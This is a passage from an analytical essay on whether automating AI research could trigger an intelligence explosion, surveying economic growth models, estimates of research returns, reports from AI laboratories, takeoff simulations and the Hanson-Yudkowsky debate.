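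His best evidence is that growth didn't speed up over the past century, even though machines took over unloading ships, assembling cars and doing calculations, and the displaced workers moved to other jobs. Companies already had a strong incentive to automate whatever was most expensive. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. He also argues that computing power grows much faster than the number of engineers who automated tasks in the past.

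Adding up many small obstacles can mislead in either direction. Clancy is right that even if each of ten problems is unlikely, at least one of them may be likely to occur. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that several of the objections depend on the same elasticity of substitution between tasks. Those objections all weaken if tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another. If tasks are hard to substitute, even a few that are difficult to automate could hold growth back for a long time.

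## Measurement: how strongly AI speeds up AI research

Clancy and Besiroglu argued about an entire economy. AI research has fewer inputs, mainly researchers and computing power, and several groups have tried to measure how progress responds to them. Most start with the ratio of λ to β. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, progress would accelerate only if this ratio were above one, or equivalently, if *B* were above zero.

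Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from records of human research. In the research equation, when growth is steady, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so the ratio is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort.

### What it took to keep Moore's law going

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared progress in fields from farming to computer chips with the number of researchers working on it. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pattern known as Moore's law, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

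Falling research productivity is weak evidence against runaway progress, though people often cite it. It shows that β is above zero, but not that β is larger than λ. Over those four decades transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times, so the ratio of λ to β for chips is about five, far above the threshold. For the economy as a whole, Jones's estimate of about 3 for β gives a ratio of only a third if λ is one.

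### Estimates for software and AI

AI algorithms have a much shorter record than chips, so researchers have also used other kinds of software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used computer chess. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, took the speed at which software improves in several fields and compared it with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025) made an estimate from computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) made one from computer vision and another from language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the results side by side:

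| Study | Field | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above one, but three of the five ranges extend well below it. Chess has the narrowest range, but chess programs are the least similar to the systems in question.

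According to Li and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a ratio of about 1.39. The paper's authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. A λ above one is unusual, since duplicated work should push it below one. Li and colleagues also take a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 from the paper, but it matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, so it probably isn't independent evidence. Li and colleagues fitted a curve to this interval that puts 74% of the probability above one, but they chose the curve's shape for illustration.

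The ratio is so uncertain partly because nobody knows how fast algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency from 1.5-fold to tenfold, although some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year. Depending on which figures you combine, the ratio ranges from about 0.4 to 3.3.

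Past gains in efficiency may also have depended on growing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older AI systems with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. Only the remaining factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, was independent of scale. At 9% a year, the ratio would be about 0.1. If training runs stopped growing, even a large automated workforce might find far fewer improvements than the historical record suggests.

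Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading, that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply of computing power, they would have looked for different methods, and nobody knows how many they would have found.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

An AI system that does research still has to test its ideas, and tests take computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far extra thinking, such as designing experiments better, can make up for running fewer experiments.

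If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is above one, a λ/β above one is enough for an explosion. If the elasticity is below one, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, and an explosion requires β to be negative. But if β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

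With an elasticity of exactly one, the ratio has to exceed one divided by labour's share of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour's share of research effort was also a third, the ratio would have to exceed three, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 firm-years of figures for OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They then examined how the laboratories responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A laboratory should buy much more computing power per employee if it can easily replace people with computing power, and only slightly more if it can't.

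On this measure, the laboratories readily substituted between researchers and computing power, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). But a laboratory with a hundred times as much computing power may not be able to run more useful experiments if its models are also a hundred times as large. In another version of the estimate, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers adds nothing unless the laboratory also runs more experiments.

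The near-zero estimate is even less reliable than its standard error suggests. The laboratories don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. In the version with large experiments, training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which builds in part of the relationship being measured. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption holds the number of large experiments constant and could make this estimate badly wrong.

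The one-third figure came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. An error in the one-third figure would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the laboratories can check whether it is.

A laboratory could answer the question much better by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

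### The 15% threshold

The ratio of λ to β describes what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI systems that do only part of the research are already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

They follow an improvement round the loop. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of all three:

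$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\;\times\;\left(\text{growth in research effort per index point}\right)\;\times\;\left(\text{index points per unit of growth in efficiency}\right)$$

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one. Because the numbers multiply, one weak step can cancel out two strong ones.

Cunningham and colleagues set λ/β to one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's data, a model trained with twice the computing power scores about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They had almost no evidence on how much each point adds to research effort, so they calculated how much each point would have to add.

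If λ/β equals one, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate the same. The 4.5-point gain that comes with a doubling of efficiency must therefore be enough to double research effort, which works out to about 15% per point, continuously compounded. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

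To see whether AI was near this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared how much it sped up engineers at two dates. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any speedup, and one influential experiment from that year found that AI slowed programmers down. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The loop would then have a strength of a little under 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

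Several of the inputs could easily be wrong. Changing them one at a time in the same formula gives:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15% | 9% |
| AI speeds up work only 1.4 to 2 times, as technical workers told METR | 15% | 2–4% |
| The fourfold speed-up applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
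| All of the speed-up came with the last eight points | 15% | 17% |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from employees judging their own work. They also point out that faster labour speeds up only part of research. Both corrections make a self-sustaining loop less likely. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, since early models were of little use to researchers. If it has risen enough, the loop could already have passed the threshold, even though the average gain is below it.

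The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better models bring in, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this reinvestment would make acceleration easier. They excluded it mainly because it works more slowly. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The 9% is good evidence that the research loop was not far above the threshold on average, but much weaker evidence of where the loop is heading.

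### Accelerations that fade or stay narrow

A loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of training than others, and they call the likely result a growth spurt. Suppose two necessary steps each take half the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5%, and no further improvement to that step can bring the cut to 50%. Progress would speed up at first and then nearly stop, unless AI learned to improve the other step too.

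A spurt can also end because a method is close to its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, engineers can at most double its performance. Some algorithms, however, have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further. An observer who saw only the pace of progress during a spurt might not be able to tell which kind of improvement was causing it.

The loop could also accelerate without much affecting the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from broad ones that people use across the economy. Narrow improvements are often easy to check, because a computer can run the new algorithm and measure the result. AI can therefore practise on them far more easily than on managing a project or deciding which scientific question matters.

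The feedback loop can continue even if AI improves only in the capabilities that help AI research. AI might improve very quickly at software and mathematics while its broader abilities lag for lack of suitable data. In that case, economic output would give little warning of an acceleration in AI. A narrow system could still end the lag if it discovered, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

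Early test results are consistent with AI models having a narrow advantage. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely succeeded at complex debugging.

### What the laboratories report

Laboratories can see much more of their own research, and in 2026 they began to publish figures about it. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared its models' research decisions with those made by people. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power that went to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months before July. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays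 for every day a person worked.

If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research workforce would have roughly quadrupled. But running time and lines of code measure activity rather than results, and an agent can spend a day on an idea that fails. Li and colleagues also note the caveat in OpenAI's report that computing power grew over the same period, so any rise in output may not be due to the agents.

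Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its model research AI does. It divided the research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and used its own AI models to rate how far each had been automated. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has published only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks are automated or use the list in their own modeling.

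Even so, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with the engineers' fourfold estimate, because if labour is a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is one, making labour four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%.

The finding is also compatible with an early self-sustaining loop. If the loop is only slightly above the threshold, the pace of progress doubles well after the loop begins. In the earlier example with *B* = 0.2, the growth rate took 2.3 years to double. METR's later estimate that progress had become 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures how fast scores rose but not how much of the speedup came from AI doing research.

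### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The research equation treats AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster and faster, but the research still depends on people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour must cover more and more tasks. The acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve quickly enough.

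The condition for efficiency is nearly the same as requiring λ/β to be above one. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving the most weight to the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

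For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and credits 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the capability ratio is 3.45, well above the required value of one, but its interval, from 0.60 to 8.22, includes values below one.

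The 60% figure looks too high. METR's time horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, which is about four doublings. If each doubling had automated 60% of the remaining work, people would have been doing less than 3% of the work they still did in early 2025. Yet by Anthropic's count, Claude led only 26% of research in August 2026. The measures aren't directly comparable, since the time horizon requires success only half the time and a company may not hand over a task that AI can do. But the gap suggests that METR's tasks don't represent AI research very well.

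Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of input values at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The draws are more useful for showing what to measure. Efficiency had the lower of the two ratios in 80% of them. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

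These results don't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated the strength of the loop while people still did much of the research. Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth would eventually head if the historical trends continued and the share of work left to people kept shrinking. A loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and still meet both conditions later. Neither calculation settles the question Whitfill and Wu raised, and Tadepalli's model omits computing power for experiments.

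### How early an observer could tell

Li and colleagues also consider the case where the true ratio is above one and AI takes over the research. They calculate how many months their ideal observer, who knows the starting pace and sees every improvement as it arrives, would need to distinguish the acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate.

With the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues, and efficiency that starts out doubling about every four and a half months, the answer depends mainly on how large each improvement is:

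| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Average time left before the singularity | Pace by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 3 times |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 11 times |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | about 90 times |

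If progress comes from many small improvements, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left. If it comes from a few large ones, the gaps between them vary so much by chance that the observer becomes confident only near the end. Li and colleagues intend the figures in months as illustrations, since nobody knows how large a typical improvement in AI is.

A real observer would probably do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that someone who didn't know the starting pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the observer also didn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements would guarantee a low error rate, because a slight enough acceleration looks the same as none.

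Measurement also depends on access to data. A laboratory can log each improvement on the day its researchers find it, whereas outsiders mostly see finished models that combine many improvements. Li and colleagues show that a coarser version of the same record can never give a more reliable answer than the full one. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, points out that what the public knows about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

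## Simulation: how fast calibrated models say AI progress would go

Outsiders who can't watch the research loop can still put the available estimates into a model and run it forward. Several groups have done so since 2021, and most of their results show the critical period lasting between a few months and ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the models share assumptions and some share authors.

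### Davidson's 2021 report

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had estimated a chance of about 50% by 2050, and 80% by 2100, of AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year. Her colleague Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to reject probabilities that high. He used growth of 30% a year by 2100 as his threshold.

He found three arguments that such growth is possible. The first is that AI could restore the loop of ideas, output and people. The second uses the models economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century. These models typically produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively, because the output of machines can be invested in more machines. The third doesn't rely on a model. Growth has risen a great deal over history, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a time to rule out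 another rise.

The historical pattern is less encouraging than it first looks, though, because growth did not keep accelerating at the same pace. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so one tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the next about 500. If the wait had shrunk by the same proportion again, growth would have reached 30% by about 1945.

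Economists' forecasts also counted against Davidson's view. In the most thorough survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Davidson gave reasons to discount this: the experts saw growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, the survey didn't mention AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. He concluded that explosive growth was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was also highly plausible.

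### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson's next large project, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), simulates how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

The simulation starts with effective computing power, which is the money spent on chips, times the computation each dollar buys, times algorithmic efficiency. The size of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do all of them would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training one to do 20% would take a ten-thousandth of that.

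Once AI can do a task, it adds to output and to research on chips and algorithms, although the tasks left to people limit both. Effective computing power grows as chips and algorithms improve and as people spend more on AI because it has become more useful. The next training run is therefore larger, AI takes over more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Nothing in this loop jumps. The transition can still be short, because its length is the gap between the two training runs divided by the speed at which effective computing power crosses it. Suppose effective computing power grows tenfold a year when AI can do 20% of tasks. It might keep that pace, or AI might speed it up evenly along the way until it reaches a thousandfold a year:

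| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Time at a steady pace | Time if AI speeds up the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000-fold | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 million-fold | 7 years | 3.8 years |

Davidson's own median was about three years. He thought there was roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than a year, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten.

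The size of the gap is the input that matters most, and it has the least evidence behind it. Nobody had measured how much more computing power an AI system needs to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it, so Davidson had to rely on indirect comparisons. Anthropic's count, in which the share of its research led by AI rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, is one of the few direct measurements of anything similar. It covers one kind of work at one company, and it measures the work people handed over to AI rather than the work AI could do, which is what Davidson's model uses.

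### Investors who look ahead

Spending on AI follows simple rules in Davidson's model, but in Epoch AI's *GATE*, released in 2025, investors foresee the returns and choose how much to spend. Users set how much effective computing power full automation needs, how quickly algorithms improve, how easily one task can replace another, and how costly it is to expand quickly. *GATE* then calculates investment, automation and growth together.

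With the default settings in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, growth becomes explosive well before machines can do every task, and it would be worthwhile to invest far more in AI than companies actually do. Companies may invest less because they doubt that full automation is near, or because they expect competitors to capture the profits. The gap could also mean that the default settings are too optimistic. Epoch AI offers *GATE* as a tool for exploring scenarios, so there is no single forecast to check or revise. The model's results depend most on how much computing power full automation would take.

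Foresight also makes the speed of the transition depend partly on investors' beliefs, which allows a kind of jump that Davidson's rules leave out. If investors suddenly became convinced that full automation was near, they would want to multiply their spending at once, even though the technology hadn't changed. *GATE* dampens this jump by making it expensive to build chip factories and data centres quickly.

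### How far software could go on its own

New chips and data centres take years to build, so later models simulate what AI could achieve by improving only its software. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model begins when AI can do all AI research. They were uncertain about three inputs: how much this speeds up software progress at first (2-fold to 32-fold), the ratio of λ to β (0.4 to 3.6), and how much more efficient software could become before reaching its limits (a million-fold to 10¹⁶-fold).

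Simulations using many combinations drawn from these ranges gave about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

A simplified version shows why the initial speed-up matters so much. It leaves out the limits, sets λ to one, and counts a tripling of efficiency as one year of ordinary progress. The table gives the years of progress made in the first year:

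| Initial speed-up | Ratio of 0.8 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8-fold | 4.2 | 8 | no bound |
| 32-fold | 8.3 | 32 | no bound |

With a ratio of 0.8, the acceleration fades, but an eightfold initial speed-up still produces more than four years of progress in the first year. With a ratio of 1.2, a twofold initial speed-up leads to an explosion but produces only two and a half years of progress in the first year. The probability that the acceleration fades is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive the first year would be.

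"No bound" means the formula reaches infinity within the year, so only the limits of software would stop progress. Davidson and Houlden's range for those limits is equivalent to 13 to 34 years of progress at an ordinary pace of one tripling a year.

Models that include hardware and the wider economy as well as software produce a slower but more general explosion. The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes all three, and it reaches a singularity in six years with AI doing 5% of the work outside software research.

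### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the calculation with the best-known authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also authors, so the calculation isn't an independent check on Davidson's earlier models.

The paper treats the start of the explosion and its speed separately. For the start, Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, do research projects that take people months. METR's trend implies a similar date. A time horizon of 17 hours in April 2026 that doubles every 129 days would reach about 1,400 hours by July 2028, or roughly eight months of full-time work. But this horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time, and a company might not hand over an eight-month project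 at that success rate.

In the simulation, AI does all the research and the ratio of λ to β stays between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If nothing else slows it, the pace of AI progress increases tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

According to Li and colleagues, the paper's supplement reaches this result with the research equation, setting AI labour proportional to software quality. The equation reaches infinity soon after the tenfold speed-up, and Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down.

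The year and a half depends heavily on the ratio. The table keeps β at 1.01, the paper's central value, and starts with efficiency doubling every four and a half months, as Li and colleagues do:

| Ratio of λ to β | Time until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9.6 years |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years |
| 1.39 (central value) | 1.2 years |
| 1.9 | 6 months |
| 1 or less | never |

Limited computing power for experiments could push the ratio below one, which would turn the explosion into a slowdown, according to a summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, and for their headline figure they assume that it doesn't constrain progress.

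They also discuss two obstacles that the equation leaves out. The first is data, because internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology needs slow and expensive experiments. The second is training time, because the largest runs last three months or more. Companies can keep improving a finished model or train more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much these methods can help.

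### A forecast that moved by three years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses its models to forecast calendar dates for AI progress. In April 2025 it published a scenario called AI 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

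The group's current model has more components than the research equation. It uses METR's time horizon to help predict when AI can do all the programming. Programming labour and computing power determine how many experiments researchers can run, and "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, determines how much they learn from each one. The results feed back into better software. The model's output depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves, which is hard to measure.

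The group revised its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of it came from the company's use of its own AI. More computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and METR thought that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain how long it had lasted.

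*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new forecasts. Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the team, had expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030 and now expects one in 2027. Team members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They assume nobody deliberately slows development much. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one they saw, so either something unlikely happened or the earlier model was missing something.

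A change of pace alone can move a date by this much. Suppose that in October 2026 a superhuman researcher was still 45 points away on the capability index. At the old pace of 15 points a year, it would arrive in October 2029. At 29 points a year, the pace METR measured for Anthropic's models, it would arrive in about May 2028, and sooner if progress kept accelerating.

Two things weaken the new forecasts. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The measurements also cover tasks that are easy to score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real tasks are messier and that AI completes much shorter ones than the forecasts imply. The length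 of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario projected.

Before METR's report came out, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a figure close to this with the modest speed-ups that technical workers reported to METR. With the Anthropic engineers' larger estimate, the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI already speeds up work.

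Thezvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that much of the evidence was available months earlier, and that small differences in acceleration can change the arrival date a lot.

### The results side by side

| Model | What it estimates | Result | Chance of a slow or fading transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Median of about 3 years | About 20% for more than 10 years |
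| *GATE*, 2025 | Growth under chosen assumptions | Explosive before full automation, by default | None given |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Progress from software alone | About 60% for more than 3 years' progress in under a year | About 40% for less than that |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Time to a singularity, with all software research automated and 5% of work elsewhere | Within 6 years | None given (a single run) |
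| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Time to a tenfold pace after full automation | About 1.5 years | None given; 26% on Li and colleagues' illustrative curve |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | None given |

These figures cover different stretches of the same process. Davidson's three years start when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, while Chan and colleagues' year and a half starts only once AI does all AI research, so both estimates could be correct. The AI Futures Project's date is for roughly the point where Chan and colleagues' year and a half starts.

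### Jumps that the models leave out

Nearly all of these models take inputs that change smoothly, such as computing power and the share of tasks that AI can do, so their outputs are smooth too. They can show that a continuous acceleration would be very fast, but not that a jump is unlikely, because the modellers ruled out most jumps when they wrote the equations.

Li and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They keep Chan and colleagues' values but let progress arrive as separate improvements at random times. The smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. In the random version the date varies from one simulated history to the next, and it varies more when each improvement is larger:

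| Gain from each improvement | Average time to the singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

If progress comes in large steps, the average date is later, but a very early date is much more likely. The smooth equation doesn't capture either effect. These dates are also only illustrations.

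Progress could also jump when AI takes over research. Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, but they estimate that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at costs like today's. Such companies now employ thousands. If research labour grew a thousandfold overnight, progress on the first day would be about 16,000 times as fast under the research equation with the paper's λ of 1.40, or 16 times as fast with a λ of 0.4. Neither number is a sensible forecast, because researchers have estimated λ from workforces that grew far more slowly, and the extra researchers would have to share the same computing power for experiments.

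AI would take over research gradually if it automated a few tasks at a time, but not if one essential task, such as choosing which experiments to run, limited progress until a single new model could do it.

Delays, by contrast, make growth less abrupt. As in Ord's analysis of generation times, any fixed delay removes the singularity from Li and colleagues' smooth model, but growth is still faster than exponential. With a three-month delay, about the length of a long training run, the growth rate itself would eventually rise 3.7-fold a year, and with a one-month delay it would rise 50-fold a year.

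Most of these simulations ignore that people could also change the inputs on purpose. In the model of Li and colleagues, moving half of the research effort from capabilities to safety makes the wait for the singularity about 2.6 times as long but doesn't prevent it. Moving a growing share would prevent it. With Chan and colleagues' values, growth would stay exponential if developers had moved 47% of the effort to safety by the time AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable.

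## The dispute over whether economic growth is the right comparison

Nearly all these models use equations developed for economies in which people did the thinking. In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether the history of such economies is any guide to AI. Both thought AI could bring change far faster than today's, but Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, while Yudkowsky thought one AI system could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

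### Many small innovations

In Hanson's account, most innovations are small and come from a very large number of firms. A firm gains from its own discoveries but depends much more on everyone else's. Hanson expected this to remain true once AI systems did the innovating, so he expected no single system to outpace the rest of the world.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says Hanson would be right if there were many AI projects whose systems were similar enough to use each other's improvements. A system that found a better algorithm would then earn far more by selling it to the others than by keeping it to itself, just as a novelist earns far more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping the only copy.

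Countries already share knowledge in this way, so the most advanced country doesn't pull further ahead every year, even if knowledge helps people discover more knowledge. Poorer countries can import its ideas cheaply. Yudkowsky gives the example of China, which was growing at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%. Genes for better brains, by contrast, didn't spread from early humans to chimpanzees, so the gap between the two species kept widening.

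Hanson's forecast therefore depends on how easily improvements spread between AI developers. If one company found a decisive method and kept widening its lead, that would be strong evidence against his forecast.

Hanson's own prediction about AI has not held up well. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading.

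### Growth made by unchanged brains

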